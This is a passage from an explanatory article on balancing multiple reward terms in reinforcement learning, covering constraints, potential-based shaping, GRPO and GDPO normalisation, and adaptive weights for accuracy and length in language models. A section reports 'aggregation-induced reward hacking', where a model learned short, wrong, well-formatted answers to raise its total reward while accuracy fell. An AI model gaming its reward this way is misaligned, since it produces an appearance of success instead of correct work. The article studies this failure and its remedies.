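Under a strict priority ordering, lower objectives matter only when policies tie exactly on the higher ones. If accuracy comes first, a policy that scores 1 on accuracy and 0 on the second objective beats one that scores 0.999 and 1. Exact ties are rare on a continuous scale, and an agent that estimates returns from noisy experience cannot reliably recognise them.

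Adding a threshold makes the rule more useful. The designer sets a minimum for the first objective and then maximizes the second among the policies that meet it. In the three-policy example, requiring an accuracy of at least 0.4 rules out the hasty policy. The rule then selects the balanced policy, which no choice of weights could do, because it is the faster of the two left.

Learning such a policy is harder when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose a delivery has two legs and must succeed at least 85% of the time. On each leg, a safe route always succeeds and a fast route succeeds 90% of the time.

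| | Safe route | Fast route |
|---|---|---|
| First leg | 10 hours | 4 hours |
| Second leg | 6 hours | 5 hours |

The best plan is fast and then safe, which takes 10 hours and succeeds 90% of the time. But an agent that applies the rule separately at each decision takes the fast route on the second leg, because it saves an hour and meets the 85% requirement from that point on. Two fast legs would succeed only 81% of the time, so the agent has to learn the safe route for the first leg, and the resulting plan takes 15 hours and is no more reliable.

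*A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2020) shows this kind of failure in a small task with random outcomes. Ding tried several fixes on the same kind of task. Redesigning the reward and giving the agent statistics about its overall performance both helped, but neither was fully reliable across versions of the task. Having the agent commit to a whole plan at the start gave the right answer in principle, but the number of possible plans grows too quickly for this to work on larger problems.

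Designers can also build priorities into an ordinary reward by leaving large gaps between its values. Zhou, Raman and colleagues (2022), in *Tiered Reward*, sort situations into obstacles, ordinary background and goals, and require that

r_obstacle < r_background/(1 − γ) < r_goal

The middle quantity is the return from wandering through the background forever. The condition makes reaching a goal better than wandering, and wandering better than hitting an obstacle.

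Rewards that look sensible often break this condition. Zhou and colleagues describe a small grid with γ = 0.9 and rewards of −1 for lava, −0.9 for an ordinary square and 0 for the goal. Wandering forever returns −9, so ending up in the lava for −1 is better. They also drew 1,000 random sets of rewards with lava lowest and the goal highest. In 90.5% of cases, the resulting policy was worse than some other policy at reaching the goal early and staying out of the lava, which provably cannot happen with rewards that meet the condition.

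The penalties grow exponentially with the number of tiers. With γ = 0.99, the penalty in each tier has to be more than 100 times the penalty in the tier above, so four tiers below the goal need penalties of roughly 1, 100, 10,000 and 1,000,000. The method also ranks situations rather than terms, so it suits a robot that has to reach one place and avoid others, but it does not determine how much extra energy a robot should use to walk faster.

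### Tests in place of a maximum

Yu and colleagues replace the designer's weighted reward with a list of pass-or-fail tests, each applied to a whole run. For the running walker, the cosine of the torso's angle has to be at least 0.9, the torso's height has to exceed 1.2 and the walker's speed has to reach 8. Additional measures, such as the walker's actual speed, show how well a run did on each test.

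The agent still needs a reward to learn from, so the method builds one by comparing pairs of runs:

1. If both runs pass every test, they count as equal.
2. Otherwise, the run that passes more tests is better.
3. If the numbers are equal, the method compares the tests one by one, starting with the test that past runs have failed most often.
4. If the runs still tie, it compares the additional measures, starting with the one that training has improved least.

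A neural network learns to give higher scores to better runs, and a second network spreads each score over the steps of the run. The agent trains on the resulting rewards. The designer never sets a weight between height and speed, and a run that passes every test doesn't rank higher for being even faster.

Yu and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots, with ten training runs for each algorithm. With the SAC learning algorithm, it matched or beat the hand-designed rewards. On the running task, the walker was as fast as the one trained on the product reward and also met the height requirement. With PPO, the method did well on some tasks but much worse than the hand-designed reward on others. It learned more slowly at first, and the walker's height, posture and speed fluctuated more.

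The mathematical guarantee is weaker than the results might suggest. Yu and colleagues proved that training moves the policy towards passing every test if the learned score never ranks a run that is further from passing above one that is closer. Nobody can measure that distance during training, so the four comparison steps are an informed guess at it.

Counting passes also weights every test equally. A run that passes two minor tests ranks above a run that passes only the important one, and splitting one requirement into two tests doubles its influence. Designers must also use judgement to set the thresholds. In these experiments, the tests used only quantities from existing reward functions, so earlier designers had already worked out what to measure. The method also has a balancing problem, because training the scoring network combines two quantities of different sizes. Yu and colleagues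 control the balance with a multiplier that they recommend setting to 10, and much larger or smaller values made performance worse.

### Constraints: choosing a limit instead of a weight

In *constrained reinforcement learning*, the designer maximizes the task reward subject to a limit, such as an average effort of at most L. A common method turns the limit back into a penalty and lets the training program set the weight. The agent maximizes

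task reward − λ × effort

and after each round of training the program measures the average effort C and updates the multiplier λ:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(C − L))

Here η is a small step size. If the agent uses more effort than the limit allows, λ rises and the penalty on effort increases. If the agent stays below the limit, λ falls, and it can fall to zero if the agent would stay below the limit without a penalty.

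The point-mass model provides an example of the rule, with a target at D = 0.3, a time cost of 1 per second and an effort limit of 14.1. If λ starts at 0.005, the best movement takes an effort of about 23.8, which is 9.7 over the limit. With η = 0.0002, the first update raises λ to about 0.0069. The best movement then takes an effort of 18.6, which is still over the limit, so the next update raises λ to about 0.0078. Further updates move λ towards 0.01, where the effort equals the limit. A real agent does not find the best movement after every update, so λ may overshoot and swing back.

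The implied weight depends on the distance D to the target. The effort of a movement is 12D²/T³, so holding it at L requires T³ = 12D²/L, and the duration T grows as D^(2/3). The formula for the best duration, solved for the weight, gives w = cT⁴/(36D²), where c is the penalty per second. Since T⁴ grows as D^(8/3), the weight grows as D^(8/3)/D², or D^(2/3). Doubling the distance therefore multiplies the weight by 1.59.

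| Rule | Target at 0.3 | Target at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weight of 0.01 | Duration 0.42, effort 14.1 | Duration 0.60, effort 20 |
| Fixed effort limit of 14.1 | Duration 0.42, implied weight 0.010 | Duration 0.67, implied weight 0.0159 |

Keeping the weight lets the agent spend more effort on far targets, while keeping the limit makes it slow down. Neither choice is correct in general. A limit suits a motor that overheats above a certain load, and a fixed weight suits a battery when each unit of energy is worth the same on every trip.

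The result also depends on whether the limit applies to the average effort or to the effort of each movement. If half the targets are near and half are far, the program uses a single λ when the limit is on the average, and a limit of 17.1 gives every target a weight of 0.01 again. To hold each movement to the same effort, the program needs a λ that depends on the distance to the target.

A limit has units, so a designer can take it from a motor's data sheet and check it on the finished robot. This makes it easier to state than a weight of 10⁻⁷, but choosing it is still a judgement. The limit also implies an exchange rate between the terms, which the designer may not have considered. The final λ is that rate. For the far target, λ = 0.0159 means that allowing one more unit of effort would save about 0.016 seconds. If that saving seems large or small, the designer can reconsider the limit.

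Adjusting λ works poorly when no value of λ makes the agent choose the right compromise. Suppose an agent can either work, for a reward of 3 and an effort of 10, or rest, for no reward and no effort, and its average effort must not exceed 5. The best policy within the limit is to work half the time. However, the agent does best by always working if λ is below 0.3 and by always resting if λ is above 0.3. During training, λ can swing back and forth across 0.3, so that average effort over training meets the limit while the final policy either always works, which exceeds the limit, or always rests.

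A constraint also can't be treated as a weighted sum whose weight the designer doesn't know yet. Suppose the limit on expected effort is 10. Plan X has a reward of 5 and an effort of 12, and plan Y has a reward of 3 and an effort of 8. The designer must choose Y because X exceeds the limit. Now suppose that, under either plan, there is an even chance that the job is cancelled, with zero reward and zero effort. X then has an expected reward of 2.5 and an expected effort of 6, while Y has 1.5 and 4. Both are within the limit, so the designer should switch to X for its higher reward. A weighted sum with a fixed weight wouldn't justify the switch, because the chance of cancellation halves both plans' scores and leaves their ranking unchanged.

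Bowling and colleagues use a similar reversal to show that constrained goals can violate two of the axioms behind their theorem on rewards. One of these, independence, requires that mixing each of two options with the same third outcome should not change which is better. No single reward function can represent preferences that violate this axiom. The λ from one training run is therefore a suitable weight for that task, but a different task may need a different λ.

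### Constraints on a simulated lunar robot

*Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues, October 2026) applied constraints to a four-legged robot with an arm, in a simulation of the Moon's gravity and soil. The robot had to walk over rough ground and move its hand to a given position and angle while staying within operating limits.

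One alternative to a multiplier is to turn each violation of a limit into a chance that the episode ends, so a robot that breaks a limit stands to lose its future reward. Its developers argue that multiplier methods need a separate estimate of future costs for every limit, which complicates training and makes it less stable as the number of limits grows.

The method scales down the current reward when a violation occurs, so it also weakens penalties. If a violation halves the reward, +2 falls to +1, as it should, but a penalty of −2 shrinks to −1. Breaking a hard limit removes the penalty altogether. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues therefore rewrote their terms for power, smoothness and stability as rewards that are never negative.

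The trained robot placed its hand with an average error of 3.2 cm and 6.8 degrees. It spent as little as a tenth as much time outside its soft limits as a robot trained without constraints, and it never broke a hard limit.

That is good evidence that the constraints took effect, but not that they work better than penalties. A fair test would compare them, using equal computing, with a reward whose penalty weights had been tuned for the same limits. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues cite two earlier studies of walking robots as showing that constraints are easier to tune and interpret than equivalent penalties. Ease of tuning may be the main benefit, since a well-chosen penalty can often produce the same behaviour.

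### Guidance that leaves the best policy unchanged

Limits and priorities suit terms that describe what the designer wants. A guiding term, such as the distance from a finger to a button, should help the agent learn without changing which policy is best. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that a certain form of guiding term leaves the best policy unchanged in any task.

The designer chooses a *potential* Φ, a number for each state that is higher in more promising states. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives an additional reward of

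γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Researchers call this *potential-based shaping*. To see why it is safe, add up the extra rewards over an episode that passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, with the usual discounting:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contributes +γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁), so they cancel. The same happens to γ²Φ(s₂) and to every later term except the last. After T steps, what remains is

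γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the designer sets the potential to zero at the end of every episode, only −Φ(s₀) is left. In a task that never ends, the first part shrinks to zero by itself, as long as γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. The agent's actions cannot change where it started, so the extra reward shifts every policy's return by the same amount and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

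If a finger starts 0.5 metres from a button, with Φ = −distance and γ = 0.99, the agent gets an extra reward of 0.5 for reaching the button in one step. If the finger never moves, the agent gets 0.005 at every step, which also adds up to 0.5 after discounting. Approaching the button therefore earns the same total extra reward, but sooner, which guides learning.

A plain distance penalty does change the balance. Suppose a press earns 8 but takes effort worth 10, so the best choice is to stay still. Leave out discounting, and let the reach take 16 steps at an average distance of 0.25 metres, within a trial of 80 steps:

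| Guidance | Return from pressing | Return from staying still | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −2 | 0 | Stay still |
| Plain distance penalty | −6 | −40 | Press |
| Potential-based shaping | −1.5 | 0.5 | Stay still |

The plain distance penalty makes the reach worthwhile by making every alternative worse, and a designer may be relying on this without knowing it. Replacing the penalty with its potential-based version removes that incentive, so the bonus alone has to outweigh the effort.

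One of Neuroflight's terms rewards the drone for the reduction in its tracking error since the last step. This resembles potential-based shaping with Φ = −error but leaves out γ, which adds a penalty of (1 − γ) times the new error. With γ = 0.99, the penalty is 1% of the error at every step. That is small, and a designer who wants accurate tracking may welcome it, but the guarantee that shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged no longer applies.

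Any potential Φ leaves the best policy unchanged, and so does any multiple of it, such as 10Φ. The designer can therefore choose the weight of the guiding term based only on how well the agent learns.

The proof does not cover how quickly the agent learns. If a wall stands between the robot and its goal, a potential based on straight-line distance lowers the reward for the detour around the wall. The detour is still part of the best policy, but an agent that explores little may take longer to find it than it would without the potential. The ideal potential is the best return achievable from each state, though a designer who knew those returns would already have solved the task. With that potential, on average, every correct action would earn exactly 0 and every mistake would earn less, so the agent would only need to look one step ahead.

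Shaping is not necessarily the fastest form of guidance either. Zhou and colleagues report that their tiered rewards led to faster learning than two alternatives, one of which was shaping based on subgoals.

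## How the learning algorithm changes the balance: accuracy and length in language models

Potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, but training changes the policy step by step through the updates of a learning algorithm. Many algorithms rescale rewards before using them, which makes a term's influence depend on how much it varies during training as well as on the weight the designer gave it.

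A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In reinforcement learning, the model is the policy and one complete answer is an episode. Models that reason step by step often write thousands of tokens before they reach a conclusion, and each token adds time and expense. Designers therefore add a reward for brevity to the reward for correctness.

### Advantages and group normalisation

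Most of these algorithms learn from *advantages*, which measure how much better or worse an action turned out than the policy's average result in the same situation. Training makes actions with positive advantages more likely and actions with negative advantages less likely, and advantages further from zero cause larger changes.

PPO trains a second neural network to predict the average result. Many developers of language models use a cheaper relative of PPO called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. It has the model answer each question several times and compares the answers with one another. If R is the total reward of one answer, its advantage is

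A = (R − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

This step is *group normalisation*. Subtracting the mean cancels any constant the designer adds to every answer's reward. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the scale, so multiplying all the weights by ten doesn't change the updates.

But GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards for each question separately, and this can also cancel the effect of a single weight. Suppose a model answers a question twice, both answers are wrong, and only one is short enough. The total rewards are 0 and 1 with a length weight of 1, and 0 and 0.25 with a length weight of 0.25. The advantages are −0.71 and 0.71 either way. Whenever the answers to a question differ on only one term, the weight of that term doesn't affect the advantages.

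On hard questions, many groups contain no correct answer. Rewards within those groups can differ only because of length, so GRPO trains the model towards brevity just as strongly with a small length weight as with a large one.

### Two goals for the price of one

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, January 2026) identified a related loss of information. Suppose an answer can meet two goals, each worth 1, and the model answers each question twice. The table shows the advantages under GRPO and under the paper's proposed alternative.

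| Total rewards of the two answers | GRPO | GDPO, before its final rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −0.71 and 0.71 |
| 1 and 2 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −0.71 and 0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −1.41 and 1.41 |
| Equal totals | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

When GRPO compares only two answers, one that meets both goals while the other meets neither has the same effect on the model as one that meets just one more goal than the other. The problem is less severe in larger groups. With three answers that score 0, 1 and 2, GRPO gives advantages of −1, 0 and 1, so it distinguishes all three.

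GDPO (Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization) normalises each reward within the group before adding them:

A = w₁ · (r₁ − mean of r₁)/(standard deviation of r₁) + w₂ · (r₂ − mean of r₂)/(standard deviation of r₂)

A final step rescales the advantages across the whole batch of questions, so adding more terms does not make the updates larger. Lyu, Chen and colleagues (2025) had already normalised rewards separately in *Multi-GRPO*, to train an image model to draw legible text in the right colour. They were concerned that rewards with larger values or more variation would dominate a weighted sum.

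Liu and colleagues also argue that GDPO can learn from groups where every answer has the same total reward. In their example, three answers score 1, 1 and 0 on one goal and 0, 0 and 1 on the other. Each goal produces non-zero advantages, but with equal weights they cancel exactly, so the model learns nothing from the group.

*BalCapRLa* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) extended the argument to continuous rewards. It proved that GRPO cannot distinguish two answers with the same total, whatever scores produced it, and that GDPO generally can. Whether GRPO's inability to distinguish them is a fault depends on the weights. If the designer's weights are right, two answers with equal totals are equally good and should have equal advantages. GDPO separates them only by departing from the trade-off the designer chose.

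### What separate normalisation gives up

Dividing each reward by its own standard deviation removes the scale the designer gave it. Liu and colleagues trained models to call software tools, using a correctness reward from −3 to 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. In a plain sum, correctness can count six times as much as format. GDPO with equal weights removes that ratio, whether the designer intended it or chose the range for convenience.

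Dividing each term separately also makes its influence change as the model learns. Suppose a model answers a question sixteen times, and the length reward is 1 for an answer within the limit and 0 otherwise. The table shows how far apart GDPO places an answer within the limit and one over it when the length reward has a weight of 1.

| Short answers out of 16 | Standard deviation | Gap in advantage between a short and a long answer |
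|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.52 | 1.9 |
| 12 | 0.45 | 2.2 |
| 14 | 0.34 | 2.9 |
| 15 | 0.25 | 4.0 |
| 16 | 0 | No signal |

The penalty for a long answer roughly doubles as long answers become rare, even though its weight stays the same. For the same reason, the reward for a correct answer is larger when correct answers are rare.

With continuous scores, the division can enlarge meaningless differences. *SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four answers. The model has almost mastered one term, and the scores on that term differ only by random variation of about 0.05. Only one answer succeeds on the other term. After separate normalisation, the random differences reach 1.41 and the real success 1.73, and the successful answer ranks below one that was just lucky. GRPO ranks these answers correctly because it keeps the original sizes of the differences. In another of the paper's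 examples, where the real success is worth only 0.04, GRPO fails too.

One might expect that leaving out the division would solve all of this, and some developers do leave it out. Totals of 0 and 1 then give advantages of −0.5 and 0.5, and totals of 0 and 2 give −1 and 1. Liu and colleagues tried it on the tool-calling task with a model of 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in its neural network), averaging five training runs for each method:

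| Method | Average accuracy | Answers in the correct format |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without the division | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

The format may have collapsed because the two rewards have different scales. The division makes questions where the answers differ in correctness count about as much as questions where they differ only in format. Without it, the first kind can produce advantages several times larger than the second. GDPO may have outperformed GRPO for a similar reason, since GDPO raises the influence of format relative to correctness. A GRPO run with a heavier format weight would have tested this, but Liu and colleagues did not report one for this task.

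### Accuracy against a limit of 4,000 tokens

In their main test of conflicting terms, Liu and colleagues trained three models on 40,000 competition-level math problems for 500 steps, with sixteen answers to each problem. A correct final answer earned a reward of 1, and an answer of at most 4,000 tokens earned another 1. The models could write up to 8,000 tokens during training and up to 32,000 in the tests afterwards, so a test answer could far exceed the 4,000-token target.

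The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, learned to give short answers under both GRPO and GDPO. The length reward reached its maximum within about 100 steps, while correctness fell. Correctness then recovered, more with GDPO than with GRPO. After about 400 steps, correctness declined in the GRPO run and the longest answers grew longer again.

The hardest test used problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). The table gives each model's accuracy, followed by the share of its answers that ran over 4,000 tokens.

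| Model | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, 1.5 billion parameters | 29.8%, 91.5% over | 23.1%, 10.8% over | 29.4%, 6.5% over |
| DeepSeek-R1, 7 billion | 55.4%, 85.6% over | 50.2%, 2.1% over | 53.1%, 0.2% over |
| Qwen3-Instruct, 4 billion | 63.7%, 71.3% over | 54.6%, 2.5% over | 56.9%, 0.1% over |

On AIME, every model gave much shorter answers but lost some accuracy, and it lost less with GDPO than with GRPO. AIME has only 30 problems, so each one counts for 3.3 percentage points and small differences in accuracy mean little. On easier tests, accuracy often rose and the two algorithms scored similarly. GRPO was slightly more accurate in several cases, such as the 7-billion-parameter model on the MATH benchmark (94.1% against 93.9%).

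### Why the model learns brevity first

Liu and colleagues observed that a model tends to maximise the easiest reward first, regardless of the weights. Brevity is easier to learn than accuracy because stopping sooner works on every question, whereas each problem needs its own reasoning. The length reward also varies within most groups early in training, so the model can nearly always learn from it, while a hard question may produce no correct answer to reinforce. In groups without a correct answer, GRPO cancels the length weight.

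GDPO keeps the weight in that last case because it multiplies the length advantage by 0.25 after normalising it. But its final rescaling can undo some of the reduction. If only length varied across an entire batch, dividing by the batch's standard deviation would cancel the weight again.

Correctness can be easier to learn than format. In the tool-calling experiments of He and colleagues, correctness levelled off after 25 to 30 steps, and the model learned format later. The correctness reward gave partial credit for the right tool or the right parameter name, while the format reward was all or nothing. A designer can therefore change which term a model learns first by scoring a term more or less finely, without changing its weight.

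### Lowering the length weight

A designer who cares more about correctness would naturally lower the length weight. Liu and colleagues did this with the 7-billion-parameter model, keeping the correctness weight at 1. They then repeated the runs with a conditioned reward, which gave credit for brevity only if the answer was correct. The table gives AIME accuracy and the share of answers over the length limit.

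| Length weight | GRPO | GDPO | GRPO, conditioned | GDPO, conditioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.2%, 2.1% over | 53.1%, 0.2% over | 53.3%, 29.2% over | 57.7%, 12.3% over |
| 0.75 | 51.2%, 2.5% over | 54.4%, 1.5% over | 55.5%, 38.3% over | 56.0%, 31.9% over |
| 0.5 | 52.1%, 2.3% over | 53.8%, 0.8% over | 56.5%, 43.8% over | 57.7%, 32.1% over |
| 0.25 | 53.3%, 4.9% over | 54.7%, 3.9% over | 56.8%, 51.2% over | 57.7%, 32.8% over |

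Without the condition, halving the length weight hardly changed how often answers exceeded the length limit. Only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect, and even then more than 95% of answers stayed within the limit. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the terms differing in difficulty, but the reward itself could also explain it.

Suppose a model can solve a certain problem with probability p if it keeps within the limit and with probability q if it runs over. With a length weight of w, a short answer has an expected reward of p + w and a long one has q. Running over is worthwhile only if

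q − p > w

With w = 1, a long answer can never have a higher expected reward than a short one. With w = 0.5, it does only if the extra tokens raise the chance of success by more than 50 percentage points, and with w = 0.25, by more than 25. Extra tokens are likely to help that much on few problems, since the model's average accuracy on AIME fell by only about two points when GDPO made nearly all its answers short. Weights of 1, 0.75 and 0.5 therefore favour almost the same policy, so even a model that learned perfectly would have shown little difference between them.

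The condition changes the comparison. A short answer now has an expected reward of p(1 + w), so running over is worthwhile if

q > p(1 + w)

A model might solve a problem 20% of the time within the length limit and 35% of the time beyond it. Without the condition, the short answer has the higher expected reward at all four weights, because the long answer's 0.15 gain in accuracy is smaller than the lowest weight. With the condition, the short answer is better at a weight of 1 (0.40 against 0.35) and the long one is better at 0.5 (0.35 against 0.30), so the weights that Liu and colleagues tried can affect the choice. GDPO's separate divisions shift these thresholds, but the contrast between the two reward functions remains.

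The condition also removes an easy source of reward. On a problem the model cannot solve at all, a short wrong answer used to earn the full length reward, and now it earns nothing.

In the experiment, the early fall in correctness nearly disappeared. Long answers became more common as the length weight fell, but the rise was uneven. With GDPO, their share jumped from 12.3% to 31.9% when the weight fell from 1 to 0.75, then stayed almost level at lower weights, while accuracy did not rise. The run with a weight of 1 has the best trade-off in the table, with higher accuracy than before training (57.7% against 55.4%) and far fewer long answers (12.3% against 85.6%). Removing the condition would cut long answers to 0.2% but lower accuracy by 4.6 points. Which result is better depends on how important it is to the designer to avoid long answers.

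### Brevity without a token limit

A fixed length limit treats easy and hard problems alike. In *PEAR*, Huang, Lu and Zhang (2025) noticed that models write longer answers when they are less certain about each next token, especially in the reasoning before the final answer. Their reward penalizes this uncertainty instead of counting tokens. It applies the penalty only to correct answers and gives wrong answers a fixed low score, so a model gains nothing by being confidently wrong.

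They trained three models on grade-school problems and tested them on four sets that included competition problems. Answers became 37.8% to 59.4% shorter, while average accuracy stayed within one percentage point of the untrained models. The untrained models are a lenient comparison, however, because ordinary GRPO with no brevity term raised the 4-billion model's accuracy from 81.1% to 83.1% and shortened its answers by 12%. With the uncertainty penalty, accuracy was 80.5% and answers were 59% shorter. The penalty therefore lowered accuracy by about 2.6 points compared with the same training without it.

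In other tasks, an answer can also be too short. Ye and colleagues trained models to describe images, with one reward for the share of a caption's statements that were true and another for the share of a reference description that it covered. A model can raise the first by writing very little and the second by writing a great deal. They therefore set lower and upper limits on length, relative to the reference, and rewarded good writing only when the caption's length fell between them. They chose this over a penalty proportional to the difference in length because such a penalty could push the model to the reference length before it had explored other ways of writing.

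Ye and colleagues compared their system with an earlier one, CapRL, which had the problem they wanted to avoid. CapRL's captions were about three times as long as those of the model it started from. They were much more useful for answering questions about the image but did worse in a comparison of overall quality. Ye and colleagues' captions were only a third longer than the original model's and improved on both measures, though the gain in usefulness was smaller than CapRL's. The two systems differ in many other ways, so the difference in results cannot be attributed to the length condition alone.

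### When the total rises and accuracy falls

In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) recorded a more severe version of the early fall in correctness. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on mathematics with equally weighted rewards for accuracy, format and length. Between steps 35 and 40, the average total reward rose from 1.45 to 1.97 out of 3, while the average accuracy reward fell from 0.26 to 0.09. The model had switched to short, wrong answers in the required format, which earn 2 of the 3 points.

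Reward hacking usually means that a model exploits a flaw in a reward. Here every term measured something the designer wanted, and the problem came from adding them, so Yuan and colleagues call it *aggregation-induced reward hacking*. They explain that it sustains itself because, once most answers are short and wrong, few groups contain a correct answer for the accuracy term to reinforce.

A short, formatted and correct answer would still earn the full 3 points, so on problems that the model can solve briefly, the reward weights favour the right behaviour but training fails to find it. The weights themselves may favour a short wrong answer on problems that need long reasoning, as with the 4,000-token limit.

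The same study provides some of the clearest evidence that the balance depends on the algorithm as well as the weights. Yuan and colleagues used three algorithms to train the same model on the same three equally weighted rewards. Scores are out of 100, averaged over three mathematics tests.

| Training | Accuracy | Format | Length | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 | 46.0 |
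| GRPO | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 | 75.4 |
| GDPO | 52.5 | 86.2 | 85.8 | 74.9 |
| PPO | 54.3 | 53.5 | 55.8 | 54.5 |

GRPO and GDPO reached almost the same average but balanced accuracy and length differently, and GDPO's model was 15 points more accurate. PPO barely changed accuracy or length. It may have learned less in the same time, so its higher accuracy does not show that it balances the terms better. A designer who tuned the weights with one of these algorithms would have had little idea what the same weights would produce with another.

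### Weights that follow the lagging term

Several methods from 2026 change the weights of the reward terms during training. They track the model's performance on each term and shift weight towards the terms where it is lagging.

Yuan and colleagues' version, Adaptive Multi-Reward Projection (AMRP), gives a term more weight if its average score is below that of the other terms, if its scores vary a lot relative to their average, or if it has stopped improving. It multiplies these three factors together, so the shift can be large. For example, if every reward is 0 or 1, the average scores are 0.1 for accuracy and 0.95 each for format and length, and no term's average is improving, the default settings give accuracy a weight of about 2.87 and the other two about 0.07 each. An answer that is correct but long and badly formatted then earns about twenty times as much reward as one that is short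 and well formatted but wrong.

With GRPO, this raised the model's average accuracy from 37.5 to 60.7, above its level before training. The format and length scores each fell from about 94 to about 70, and the average of all three scores fell from 75.4 to 66.8, so the adaptive method did worse by the designer's original equal weights. It looks better because most people prefer correct answers to tidy ones, but the original weights did not reflect that preference. A heavier fixed weight on accuracy might have worked as well. Yuan and colleagues tried a fixed ratio of 2 to 1, which gave an accuracy of 45.9, but they did not try anything close to the ratio of about 40 to 1 in the example above.

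On another task, the gain did not depend on the designer's priorities, because both scores improved. Yuan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer questions with citations, and the adaptive weights raised correctness from 37.4 to 65.7 and citation quality from 81.0 to 85.4.

The other methods use different signals:

- SAW, the method of He and colleagues, weights each term by the standard deviation of its scores divided by their average, so terms on which all answers score alike lose weight. On tool calling, it raised the 1.5-billion model's accuracy from 32.6% to 33.5% with GRPO and from 33.8% to 34.0% with GDPO.
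- Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JudgePanel*, trained a model to judge other models' answers. The designer sets a target for each term, and a term gains weight while its score is below the target. Accuracy on one benchmark rose from 87.5% to 90.0% with GRPO and from 89.7% to 91.3% with GDPO.
- Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Focal Reward*, applied the idea to written criteria that another model scores. With a 7-billion model, the pass rate on the hardest criteria rose from 39.2% to 47.4% on general questions, while the rate on easy criteria hardly changed (88.6% to 88.2%).

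The gains are mostly modest, but they appear across different tasks and add to those of GDPO in most comparisons. In JudgePanel, GRPO with adaptive weights slightly outscored GDPO with fixed weights, so changing the weights can help about as much as changing the normalisation. These methods also add little training time. He and colleagues measured less than 3% extra time per training step, against roughly 160% to 190% for an earlier method that computes a separate update for each term.

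### Whose priorities?

A term's score can lag because the term is difficult, because the designer deliberately gave it a low weight, or because it conflicts with something more important. Average scores alone don't show which reason applies. An adaptive method may therefore put most of its weight on a minor requirement that the model rarely meets.

Most of the methods also let the designer set priorities. SAW multiplies its own weights by the designer's, and AMRP can do the same. But the adaptive factor can be much larger than the designer's. Focal Reward multiplies each weight by roughly the square of the room left for improvement, so a criterion that the model satisfies 50% gets a factor of about 0.25, and one that it satisfies 95% gets about 0.0025. Even if the designer had made the nearly satisfied criterion twice as important, the other would still count about fifty times as much.

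The experiments suggest that the designer's priorities fade. Huang and colleagues started Focal Reward from equal weights and from weights that a language model had proposed for each criterion. After the adjustment, the two sets were very similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9, where 1 means identical proportions. They present this as robustness, which is an advantage for a designer who has no firm view, but it also means that the stated preferences of a designer who has one have much less effect.

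AMRP gives a similar result. When Yuan and colleagues gave accuracy twice the priority of format or length, the model's average accuracy was 60.2, compared with 60.7 under equal priorities, so the higher priority made no visible difference. They report that it did beat using the same ratio only as a starting point, which gave 57.4.

JudgePanel's targets give the designer more control. A target works much like the effort limit in constrained reinforcement learning. A designer who considers format minor can set a low target for it, and the method will stop adding weight to format once the model reaches that level. The method also keeps each weight between a minimum and a maximum, so no term can dominate the reward or drop out of it.

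## Tuning by trial and error, and why the results do not carry over

Most designers change the weights by hand between training runs, rather than using adaptive methods that change them during a run. They write a weighted sum, train an agent, watch what it does, adjust a weight or add a term, and train again. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a benchmark for software that automates this loop, notes that the loop is jokingly called "graduate student descent", after gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network.

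In a survey of 24 practitioners by Booth and colleagues, 92% had designed rewards by trial and error. The sample was small, but Knox and colleagues found the same practice in research on self-driving cars. Eight of the research teams they contacted described how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had started with a weighted sum and adjusted its weights or terms until the agent drove acceptably.

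The surveyed practitioners judged their rewards mostly by watching the trained agent (18 of 24) or plotting a performance measure (15). Thirteen had changed the reward because the agent stopped improving too early, and seven because it had found a loophole. Fifteen had started from someone else's reward function, so weights are often used in settings their first designer never tried.

Knox and colleagues object that this kind of tuning changes the problem to suit one attempt at solving it. A designer who tunes the weights on short training runs may then train for much longer, with unknown effects. A comparison of two algorithms will favour whichever one the designer used while tuning. Knox and colleagues make an exception for guiding terms that the designer keeps separate from the true reward, which they count as part of the solution.

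### A grid with food and water

Booth and colleagues tested how serious the problem is in a small simulation called Hungry Thirsty. An agent has 200 steps on a grid of 6 × 6 or 4 × 4 squares, with food in one corner, water in another and walls between some squares. At each step it can move in one of four directions, eat or drink. Eating works only at the food and only if the agent is not thirsty, and it prevents hunger for one step. Drinking at the water removes thirst, which returns with 10% probability at each later step.

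The task metric is the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry. A good agent eats until it becomes thirsty, walks to the water, drinks and walks back.

Every reward function in the study has four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. The table gives the task metric in this form, along with two reward functions discussed below. "Fed" means not hungry.

| Reward function | Hungry, thirsty | Hungry, not thirsty | Fed, thirsty | Fed, not thirsty |
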